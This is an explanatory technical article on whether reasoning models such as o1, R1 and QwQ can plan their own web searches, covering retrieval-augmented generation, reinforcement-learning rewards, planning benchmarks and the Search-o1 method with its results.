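# Large reasoning models as planners of their own search

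## Retrieval, reasoning models and the decisions in a search

A large reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. These models became known for their results in mathematics and programming, where the problem usually includes the information needed to solve it. Many other questions depend on a fact in some document, which the model may not be able to recall. People often expect a reasoning model with a search tool to handle such questions by itself, using its chain of thought to work out what it lacks, look it up, weigh the results and stop searching in time. These are separate abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

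### Parametric knowledge and retrieval

A language model takes some text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. Training on large amounts of text sets the model's weights, the numbers used in these computations, and stores many facts in them. What the model can reproduce from its weights, without consulting a document, is its parametric knowledge. Its knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer this way from those it can't. Nobody can determine this boundary by inspecting the weights, and a model asked a question beyond it often gives a fluent false answer.

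Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, added a second memory that people can edit and inspect, and the name of their method, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, stuck. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network, the retriever, turns the question $x$ and every passage $z$ into vectors $q(x)$ and $d(z)$, and scores each passage by how well the two line up:

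$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z)^\top q(x)\big)$$

Another network, the generator, reads the question with a passage pasted next to it and assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$. The system takes the $k$ best passages and weights the generator's output by the retriever's scores:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

On Natural Questions, a test set of real search queries, this method got 44.5% of answers exactly right. A model with 11 billion parameters, more than 25 times the generator's 400 million, got at most 36.6% without retrieval.

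In the same experiments, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the fetched passages contained the answer, so its weights must have supplied part of what it needed. A correct answer from a system with search therefore doesn't show that the search contributed. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, say retrieval deserves credit on a given question only if the model fails without the evidence and the evidence changes its answer.

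Most RAG systems built since 2020 are simpler than the original. A program sends the user's question to a search engine, pastes the top few passages into the prompt and lets an off-the-shelf model answer. Each step runs once, in that order, whatever the question.

### Chains of thought and outcome rewards

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained these steps by prompting a model with a few worked examples that had the steps written out. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so each step can build on earlier ones. In a reasoning model, this text is called the reasoning trace and can get very long, but it adds no facts from outside the model. In a survey of reasoning agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe chain of thought as confined to a "closed world" of what the model already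 holds.

Reinforcement learning is how developers get from prompted steps to a reasoning model. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that better-scoring attempts become more probable. Under an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

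$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say the model makes four attempts and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right attempt gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. That number applies to the attempt as a whole. If the right attempt wandered through a pointless detour, training makes the detour more probable too. And since the reward contains no term for planning, a model picks up planning this way only insofar as planning leads to right answers.

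### Four decisions and one question

Anyone who looks something up, person or program, settles four things along the way.

1. Whether to search at all. Searching when it cannot improve the answer is over-search. Failing to search when it would help is under-search.
2. What to ask. The user's question is often a poor query, because the document that holds the answer uses other words.
3. How to judge what comes back. The troublesome results are hard negatives, documents that resemble the question closely and don't help to answer it.
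4. When to stop, either with an answer or with an abstention, which means declining to give a definite one.

Tang and colleagues count in much the same way, and add the choice of which source to consult.

The question "Which university did the director of the film Parasite attend?" has two hops, because the search for where the director studied depends on first finding out who the director is. A fixed RAG pipeline searches for the question as typed. The passages closest to it in wording are probably about films called *Parasite*, of which there are at least two, the 2019 South Korean thriller and a 1982 American horror film by Charles Band. A passage about the 2019 film will name its director, Bong Joon Ho, but probably won't include where he studied. That fact is in a biography, in a sentence about enrolling in 1988 that mentions neither the film nor directing. The pipeline can't send a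 second query, so the generator has to answer anyway. It may recall the university from its weights, in which case the retrieval contributed almost nothing, or it may name a plausible wrong one.

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. For the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", a retriever finds the Wikipedia page on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, but the page doesn't include the country. Finding it requires another search, on the manufacturer, Mack Rides.

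With a search agent, the model itself makes these choices while it runs. To search, it writes a call in an agreed format, and the harness, the program around the model, pauses it, runs the search and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. For the *Parasite* question, the reasoning trace might start by settling on the 2019 film and naming Bong as its director, which a large model can very likely recall, so the first hop needs no search. If the trace then shows doubt about the university, the model should next write a query such as "Bong Joon Ho education", which shares no words with the user's question. Suppose the search returns a biography that mentions Yonsei University, where Bong studied sociology, but also Yeungnam University, where Bong's father taught, Seoul National University, where a brother is a professor, and the Korean Academy of Film Arts, where Bong trained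 after graduating. The model has to judge the result by matching the right institution to the right person, then answer "Yonsei" and stop. If the search had returned only pages on the 1982 film, the model should not have stopped there.

The plan in this walk-through (settle the director, then look up the university) existed only as sentences in the reasoning trace. That is implicit planning: no separate planner, no fixed schedule. Explicit planning puts the plan or the search schedule in a step, module or program of its own. Liu and colleagues describe many current tool-using systems as following a "plan before action" strategy, in which the model first generates a structured plan and then executes it. They write a single step of an agent as

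$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\;\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything so far, $z_t$ the new reasoning and $a_t$ the action, a search or an answer. Under implicit planning, whatever plan there is lives in $z_t$, and the model can rewrite it after every result. An explicit plan exists before the searches begin, so a person can inspect it and a program can enforce it, but a surprising result may leave it out of date.

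### Where earlier systems put the decisions

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers loosened the fixed pipeline, mostly by basing search decisions on a rule, a probability or a helper model. IRCoT, a system by Khot and colleagues, first searches with the question. The model then writes one sentence of a chain of thought, which becomes the next query, and the two steps alternate until the text contains "answer is" or eight steps have passed. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, in which the model drafts its next sentence. If any token in the draft has a probability below a set threshold, the program searches again and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added "reflection tokens" to the model's vocabulary, which mark whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports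 the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is on a scale from one to five. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) used a small classifier to sort each question into no retrieval, one retrieval or several rounds before the main model wrote anything.

IRCoT suits the *Parasite* question well, since a sentence naming Bong as the director makes a decent query for the biography. On four sets of multi-step questions, with a version of GPT-3 as the model, it found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did. Answer scores rose by 7 to 13 points on three of the sets. On the fourth, retrieval improved by 21 points but the answers didn't improve. Khot and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-3 already held the relevant facts. IRCoT has no way to detect this, and it searches after every sentence.

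FLARE decides when to search by assuming that low-probability words in a draft signal missing knowledge, so a wrong name that the model gives a high probability will not trigger a search. Even when FLARE does search, an error in the draft can lead to a bad query. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the model drafts that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania (it was Delaware), and searching with that sentence may bring back pages that mislead the model further. To avoid this, they blank out the low-probability words, or have a model turn them into a question, before searching.

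Self-RAG learns its reflection tokens by imitation, without an outcome reward. GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of token, a critic model learned to reproduce the labels, and the critic then annotated the text used to train the final model. The final model therefore learns to predict GPT-4's judgement of whether documents would help, and nobody checked whether they actually did. Jeong and colleagues came closer to checking by running all three strategies on their training questions and labelling each question with the simplest strategy that got it right. When all three failed, they chose the label from the question's source, assigning one retrieval to questions from single-hop datasets and several rounds to those from multi-hop ones.

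A good classifier saves a lot of time. Tang and colleagues report that Adaptive-RAG's three routes take 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per question. Forcing the longest route on questions that need one search takes about nine times as long and lowers the answer score by 3.7 points. However, the classifier chooses a route before the system retrieves any evidence, and its labels reflect what one model could do. If a newer model can recall where Bong studied, the right label for the *Parasite* question changes from several rounds of search to none.

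### Who directs the workflow

Liang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2*, surveyed these systems together with the newer ones and split them into two kinds. In predefined reasoning, retrieval follows a path that designers laid out, possibly with branches and loops. In agentic reasoning, the model directs its own retrieval as it goes. The agentic kind includes systems that rely on instructions, such as Search-o1, and systems trained with reinforcement learning, such as Search-R1. It also includes ReAct, a 2022 prompting method that alternates written thoughts with search calls, so models could direct their own search before reasoning models existed. Liang and colleagues expect reasoning models to do this better, "implicitly deciding when and how to retrieve information". They present this expectation as the premise behind the approach, and it needs testing.

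The line between predefined and agentic search is not clear-cut. Liang and colleagues classify Self-RAG as predefined reasoning, yet their summary table lists its control as "agentic", which seems fair because the model emits the token that triggers the search. Liu and colleagues count both Self-RAG and IRCoT as agentic search. Tang and colleagues place IRCoT and FLARE among loops that a designer has fixed, and treat Self-RAG as an early step toward agents.

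Tang and colleagues' review, from late 2026, distinguishes pipelines from agents by "who decides the control flow", meaning which steps run, in what order and how often. The designer decides this beforehand in a pipeline, while the model decides it at run time in an agent. A system can search twenty times, or have a dozen components, and still be a pipeline. They add that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

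It helps to ask who makes each of the four decisions, because designers often leave some to the model and keep others. IRCoT lets the model word the queries but uses a rule to decide when to search. A full search agent leaves all four decisions to the model, although the harness may still cap the number of searches. The model does not choose the index either. The copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used dates from five months before the premiere of Bong's *Parasite*, and even the best-planned search cannot fetch a page the index lacks.

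## Why reinforcement learning on reasoning is expected to teach search planning

The case for leaving all four decisions to a reasoning model starts from how such a model learns to reason. It has three premises:

1. Large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model certain habits. It breaks problems into parts, checks its own steps, backs out of dead ends and writes out its doubts.
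2. Each habit corresponds to one of the four decisions in a search.
3. The habits carry over from the training problems to the gathering of information.

If all three premises hold, a developer who gives such a model a search tool shouldn't have to add much planning machinery. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a search agent on this idea in *Search-o1*. There is good evidence for the first premise but much less for the third.

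### What o1 and R1 learned

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split tricky steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the current one failed. But OpenAI did not describe the training problems there, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders could check little of this account.

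In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described two models and a training recipe that outsiders could study. The first model, R1-Zero, started from a model that had only learned to predict text. A short template told it to write its reasoning and then its answer. A program scored each answer 1 if it matched the reference or passed the tests and 0 otherwise, and added a reward for following the format. Training used group relative policy optimization, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

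That reward has no term for checking or backtracking, but an attempt that rechecks a line and catches a mistake is more likely to earn it. DeepSeek-AI found that responses grew longer throughout training and that the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In one trace, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and starts again from the original equation. When the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

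Reinforcement learning did not start from nothing. The starting model had been pretrained on text that contained a great deal of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI think this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1, the version meant for general use, also trained on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions before its own reinforcement learning. Annotators and another model had rewritten these solutions in a conversational first person. DeepSeek-AI preferred examples that included reflection and verification, and they warn that the vivid style of R1's traces mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". So when R1 writes that it isn't sure, the wording is partly a product decision. It may still correlate with a real lack of knowledge, but that has to be measured.

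Still, models from more than one company show these habits. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) collects analyses in which researchers split reasoning traces into steps and mapped how the steps connect. Reasoning models typically define the problem, decompose it, rework their reasoning several times and then settle on an answer. They explore and validate more than the base models do. One of these analyses attributes their better results mostly to trying more varied routes, since their individual steps are not much more accurate.

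### Where the habits fit a search and where they don't

The *Parasite* question illustrates the second premise. The model decomposes the question into who the director is and where the director studied. It searches when it is uncertain about the university, checks that it has matched the right institution to the right person, and backtracks by dropping a query that returns the wrong film. It can stop once no uncertainty remains.

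Search resembles mathematics less closely than this suggests. In mathematics, a model can usually settle a doubt by thinking, for example by redoing a sum or putting a solution back into the equation. Thinking longer won't settle a doubt about where somebody studied unless the fact is somewhere in the weights and a longer trace helps the model recall it, which does happen. Checking differs too, because a biography that names the wrong university can be perfectly consistent, so the model needs a second document to find the error. Search also lacks the clear stopping point that a verified solution provides, since another page might always contradict the last one.

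### Plans written without a search tool

If the habits carry over by themselves, reasoning models should show signs of planning a search before anyone gives them a tool, and some do. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions with search disabled and noted in a footnote, without a count, that the traces often contained search plans anyway. *Search-o1* contains a similar example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. Unsure about epistasis, a genetics term for one gene altering the effect of another, the model writes "Let me look up epistasis quickly." Its next sentence starts to define epistasis as if it had searched, though it had not.

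It is unclear how strong these search plans are as evidence. People often write "let me look that up", so a model could pick up the phrase from ordinary text. Google also offers Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the models in the footnoted experiments, with search, and Gekhman and colleagues used that version to check facts. The model's search plans could be left over from training with that tool, which would make them poor evidence for habits learned on mathematics.

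A plan in the reasoning trace does not necessarily affect the answer. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning on, it wrote a trace that only restated the question and planned a search, then gave the right year, 2018. It still answered 2018 when they replaced that trace with "Let me think." repeated to about the same length. In this case the extra computation from writing more tokens probably corrected the answer, and the plan's content contributed nothing.

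There is firmer evidence that models settle in advance how long to think. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations (the numbers inside the network) of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, after each model had read a mathematics question and before it wrote any reasoning. A simple linear formula applied to these activations predicted the length of the reasoning that followed, with a correlation of 0.84 in one model and above 0.8 in a range of others.

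A correlation like that could mean only that the activations reflect how hard the question is, so the experimenters intervened on the activations. They subtracted the average activations on the easiest questions from those on harder ones, and got almost the same direction whichever harder level they used. Pushing the activations one way along this direction made traces shorter and generally less accurate. Pushing them the other way made traces longer and sometimes improved accuracy, as when a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME rose from 50.4% to 55.0%. The intervention works by making the token that ends the reasoning more or less probable.

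This is a form of implicit planning, and it resembles the decision about when to stop. But Sheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, where hard questions often need a longer trace. A question about an obscure person's education may be hard in a way that more thinking can't fix, and a model that responds to difficulty by thinking longer would then be thinking when it should be searching. The length of a trace also doesn't show what the plan contains.

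The third kind of evidence is closer to search and comes from rerankers, models that read the passages a search engine has found and put the most useful ones first. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, observed that rerankers trained to reason outline what an answer requires before they judge any passage. Asked why hair turns grey, one first lists mechanisms that a good passage might explain, such as stem cells, oxidative stress and telomeres. The paper gives four examples, two from each of two models. However, these models learned to reason while learning to rank, and they already had the passages, so they did not have to work out what to search for.

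Kim and colleagues then trained a reranker to write its outline as numbered steps. A separate program scored the steps, picked one, and used it to bring in documents that the first search had ranked too low. For a query about the mechanism of mental tiredness, expanding on the step "Differentiate between acute mental fatigue and chronic fatigue" left the right document outside the top hundred, while expanding on another step in the same outline, about physiological mechanisms, brought it to first place. Over a whole benchmark of difficult searches, the program's choice of steps raised the ranking score from 20.2 to 24.7 (out of 100). The model's plan was therefore useful, but it took an outside program to get the benefit.

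### Kambhampati's objection

Some researchers doubted that language models plan in any sense. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that the models instead do "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, they piece together a likely continuation from their training text, and the result looks like a plan if that text contains enough plans.

The evidence came from Blocks World, a classic test in which a program must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems. Kambhampati's group then replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, without changing the logic, and GPT-4's performance fell sharply. Such renaming does not affect conventional planning programs. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating a model's intermediate text as a record of thinking, reproduces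 R1's trace on a planning problem of this type, where the task is to get "object c to crave object a".

Kambhampati also distinguished between two things a planner needs: general knowledge of how a task goes, which language models have in abundance, and the ability to assemble that knowledge into steps that don't interfere with one another. A chatbot can produce a wedding plan that looks reasonable, but problems appear when someone tries to carry it out. In two studies from Kambhampati's group, having models criticise their own plans made performance worse, because the models accepted bad solutions and rejected good ones.

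Reasoning models have partly overcome earlier language models' weakness at planning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that o1-preview solved 52.8% of the renamed Blocks World problems, far more than any earlier model, and describes the change as a move from approximate retrieval to "approximate reasoning". In the follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which used freshly randomised names, accuracy fell to 37.3%, and each problem took 111 seconds on average. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about an eighth of a second each.

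The gap has since narrowed considerably. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on tasks from the 2023 International Planning Competition, again with the names scrambled. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved 20 tasks in their normal wording and none in the scrambled version. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, still recognised some of the domains, so the cleanest test is the four it didn't recognise, where it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after scrambling. It also wrote far more reasoning on the scrambled versions, which is consistent with working out the plans rather than remembering them. Some of the valid plans in the study have more than 200 steps. The two models differ in much besides reasoning training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect, but it is no longer plausible that all language models merely retrieve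 their plans.

The ability to plan alone varies from model to model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared models planning alone with a system that hands the problem to an outside planner. Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% either way. With the planner, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of four test sets and above 90% on the fourth, but it did much worse alone.

Both success and failure at Blocks World are weaker evidence about search planning than they may seem. Kambhampati's worry about steps that interfere with each other has less force in search, because looking something up rarely undoes an earlier look-up, whereas moving a block can easily undo an earlier move. A model can also revise its search plan after every result. But a Blocks World problem includes the starting position, the legal moves and the goal, while someone planning a search doesn't know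 what is in the documents and may not know which fact is missing. A model could therefore be perfect at Blocks World without any practice at planning with such incomplete information.

### What the training problems left out

The weak point of the third premise is that R1's training did not involve looking up information. Its checkable training data consisted of about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens and contained everything a solver needed apart from general mathematical knowledge. The bug-fixing tasks came with the faulty code. The science questions are a partial exception, since many in chemistry or biology depend on a fact that the question doesn't supply, but the model had to recall that fact from its own weights.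 It could not ask for information, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that it could not use search engines or calculators.

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, went further in the same direction when preparing data for a comparable model. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that the team started with several hundred thousand competition-grade problems, more than 80% of them mathematics, and first removed every question with an incomplete statement or unclear requirements. That makes sense for mathematics, where a question with a missing condition has no answer to check against. But a search planner must first notice that something is missing, and the cleaning removed the questions on which a model could have practised this.

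*Seed1.5-Thinking* describes dropping any question that the model gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, because neither kind changes the weights usefully. Group relative policy optimization has the same effect without a filter. If all 16 attempts at a question earn 0, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For example, when a model is trained without a search tool on a factual question beyond its knowledge, all the attempts fail, including any in which it recognised that it didn't know, and none of them becomes more or less probable.

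This training rewarded the model for continuing to reason but never for searching. Such a model would probably search too little when first given a tool, or at least reason around gaps that a single query would fill, as QwQ did with epistasis. DeepSeek-AI wrote that an environment for training tool use is "not hard to build" and expected the next version to be able to use tools. This is a sensible answer, but it abandons the strong form of the argument, that planning skills learned on mathematics are enough. The model now has to learn to search by practicing it, and what it learns will depend on the reward.

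### When a search is worth its cost

To see what a reward should teach, it helps to write down when a search is a good idea. Count a right answer as worth 1 and anything else as worth 0. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a right answer without the search, $p_1$ the chance with it, and $c$ the cost of the search in the same units, covering time, money and the user's patience. Answering now is worth $p_0$ on average. Searching and then answering is worth $p_1 - c$. The search is therefore worth making when

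$$p_1 - p_0 > c$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each search subtracts 0.05. If the model has a 90% chance of being right without searching and a 92% chance after a search, then $p_1 - p_0$ is 0.02, which is less than the penalty, so the model should answer at once. Its expected reward is then 0.90, compared with 0.87 if it searches. For a question the model probably can't answer without searching, say $p_0 = 0.30$ and $p_1 = 0.85$, the gain of 0.55 is much larger than the penalty.

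The same rule determines when to stop searching. After each result, the model's current chance of being right replaces $p_0$, and the model should keep searching only while the next search is worth more than the resources it uses.

Multi-hop questions complicate this. Suppose a question needs two searches, each with a penalty of 0.10. The first only identifies a person and leaves the chance of a right answer at 0.30. The second finds the fact about that person and raises the chance to 0.80. The rule would reject the first search on its own, because it gains nothing and incurs a penalty of 0.10. But the two searches together give 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, twice the value of answering immediately. So $p_1$ has to be the chance of success under the best plan that begins with this search, and $c$ the total penalty for that plan. The decision therefore requires planning as well as a measure of confidence.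 It also requires estimates of both what the model can recall and what the search engine is likely to return. Training without a search tool gives practice only at estimating recall, at best.

### What an outcome reward teaches instead

Under an outcome reward, an attempt earns 1 with probability $p_1$ if it includes a search and $p_0$ if it doesn't. The reward leaves out the search cost, which is the same as setting $c$ to zero. In the first example, the rule becomes 0.02 > 0, so the model should search every time. Training on this reward should therefore lead to over-search, which researchers have since measured directly.

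The prediction concerns the direction of training more than its speed. If half the attempts include a search, the average reward is 0.91 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. A gain of 0.02 is then worth about 0.07 standard deviations of advantage, so training will move slowly. A gain of 0.55 is worth about 1.1. Training should therefore fix serious under-search fairly quickly, then drift toward unnecessary searching if it runs long enough. Searching usually carries a small indirect penalty too, because attempts have a maximum length and one that reaches it before answering earns nothing.

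If the search results in training are useless, for instance because the index doesn't hold the relevant pages, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and the reward doesn't favour searching. If the results also distract the model or use up its space, $p_1$ drops below $p_0$, and training makes searching less probable until the model stops doing it. The same reward can thus produce a model that searches constantly or one that never searches, depending on the quality of the search engine used in training, and neither model would have learned the rule.

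Abstention has a similar problem. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" earns 0, exactly like a wrong answer, while a guess with any chance of being right earns something on average. To make abstention worthwhile, a developer could subtract a penalty $w$ for each wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p - w(1-p)$, so the model should answer only when

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

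With a penalty of $w = 1$ for a wrong answer, the model should abstain whenever it is less than 50% sure. A pure outcome reward has no penalty ($w = 0$), so the model should always guess, however unsure it is.

R1's science questions had four to eight options. When the model can't answer a four-option question, a blind guess is right one time in four. Training then makes the lucky guess more likely, and wrong guesses and admissions of ignorance less likely. ByteDance recognized part of this problem and turned multiple-choice questions into questions with open answers so that guesses would seldom be rewarded, but abstaining still wasn't rewarded either.

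o1's behaviour is consistent with this cause, but outsiders can't confirm the link because OpenAI hasn't published the model's reward. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that o1-preview called only 27% of 100 unsolvable Blocks World problems impossible. When the names were scrambled, that figure fell to 16%, and the model also called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible, so its answer of "impossible" was only weak evidence that no solution existed.

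## Adding search to a model that already reasons

One way to test whether reasoning habits carry over to search is to take a reasoning model without search training and tell it in the prompt that it may search. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this in-context search, which needs no training but may be unstable across subjects. A well-known example is Search-o1, which Li and colleagues built in January 2025 around QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

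### The Search-o1 loop

The prompt tells the model that it can search the web by writing a query between two special markers, and that the results will appear between two others. It sets a maximum number of searches and gives a short example, in which the model thinks it might need to look something up and then writes a query. There is no rule about when a search is worthwhile. The harness then runs this loop:

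1. The model writes its reasoning trace as usual.
2. When the marker that closes a query appears, the harness pauses the model and extracts the query.
3. The harness sends the query to the Bing search engine and fetches the text of up to ten pages.
4. In a separate run, the same model reads those pages along with the query and the reasoning so far. Its instructions are to extract whatever helps with the query, or to write that it found nothing helpful. Li and colleagues call this pass Reason-in-Documents.
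5. The harness inserts only this condensed result into the main trace, and the model continues from there.
6. The loop repeats until the model gives its final answer. Once it reaches the search limit, it has to finish with what it has.

The condensing pass is there because web pages are long and repetitive, and inserting them whole can disrupt the reasoning. Li and colleagues also suspect that training for reasoning has weakened these models' ability to read long documents.

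On the *Parasite* question, the model would search for "Bong Joon Ho education" as before, but the biography would not enter the main trace. The condensing pass would read the page and return one sentence, that Bong studied at Yonsei University, leaving out the other institutions on the page.

The main model therefore decides when to search, what to ask and when to stop, but most of the judging happens in the condensing pass. If that pass had picked the father's university by mistake, the main model could not have checked, because it never saw the pages. One of Li and colleagues' examples contains a similar error. In a chemistry question about how many carbon atoms a molecule has after three reactions, the model searches for how the first reaction works. The condensing pass explains that reaction, but it also goes beyond the query and wrongly concludes that the final product has 10 carbon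 atoms. The last reaction adds a carbon atom, so the right answer is 11, which the main trace reached anyway.

### Whether "perhaps" marks missing knowledge

Li and colleagues motivated Search-o1 by noting that QwQ wrote "perhaps" an average of more than 30 times per answer on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. They took such words as signs of knowledge gaps that a search could fill.

The count alone doesn't establish this. QwQ got 58.1% of these questions right without searching, so many of the traces full of "perhaps" must have led to correct answers. The examples that Li and colleagues quote also express different kinds of doubt. In one, the model wonders whether it has misread a chemical name, and in another it considers an alternative course for a reaction. In a third, it describes quinuclidine as a seven-membered ring that is "likely" to lack the required symmetry. The model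 hedges its conclusion about symmetry, but the underlying mistake is in its description, because quinuclidine is a cage of six-membered rings.

Later measurements found that reasoning models are more likely to be wrong when their traces contain hedging words. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice sets, including GPQA. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedging words, and 96% of those ended in the right answer. Overall accuracy was around 80%, so roughly three in four of the traces with hedges were right too. A harness that searched at every hedge would mostly search when the model was going to be right anyway.

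Models also differ a lot in how often they hedge. Only 4% of the traces from Qwen3-4B had no hedges, compared with 30% from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Pandey and colleagues got a better signal by dividing the number of hedges by the number of checking phrases (plus one), reasoning that doubt matters less once the model has checked it. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The ratio scored 0.75, about the same as asking the model to state its confidence. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which times searches from outside the model, found a larger gap, with 0.83 for stated confidence and 0.71 for a small network that used hedge counts among other features.

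Hedges in the final answer are even less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. A search triggered by hedges would miss most errors.

Search-o1 doesn't use the words as a trigger, so its results don't depend on this reading of them.

### Results with and without search

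Li and colleagues ran QwQ on the same questions in four ways:

- no search;
- one-shot RAG, with ten documents for the question as typed;
- the search loop without the condensing pass, where the model sees short snippets and can ask for full pages;
- the full Search-o1 method.

The first five rows of the table are reasoning tasks, scored as the percentage solved. The other six are factual question sets, scored as the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly need a single fact, and the remaining four are multi-hop.

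| Task | No search | One-shot RAG | Search loop | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 58.1 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| MATH500 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | 82.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 33.0 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| Natural Questions | 23.0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | 53.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
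| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 34.2 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.4 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| MuSiQue | 9.0 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Bamboogle | 38.4 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

The gains on the reasoning tasks are small, about 11 of 198 questions on GPQA and one question each on AMC and AIME. A larger GPQA set of 546 questions provides stronger evidence of a gain in science, with accuracy rising from 51.8% without search to 54.6% with one-shot RAG and 57.9% with Search-o1. Chemistry remained weak even with search. Search-o1 answered 40.7% of the chemistry questions in the larger set correctly, compared with 72.6% for human chemists.

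One-shot RAG sharply lowered QwQ's programming score, and Search-o1 only brought it back to the level QwQ reached without any documents. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) also found this weakness when it compared reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families. Adding documents at the start helped the reasoning models little and lowered their accuracy in several settings.

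The method helped most on multi-hop questions. Averaged over the four multi-hop sets, exact matches rose from 33.9% with one-shot RAG to 41.8% with the search loop and 44.0% with the condensing pass added. Most of the gain therefore comes from letting the model search again after seeing a result, as the *Parasite* question requires. On the two single-fact sets, the loop was no better than one-shot RAG on average, and on TriviaQA one-shot RAG beat the full method.

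When a run with retrieval ended without a final answer, Li and colleagues substituted the answer from the run without search. The scores in all the search columns may therefore include some correct answers that search had no part in.

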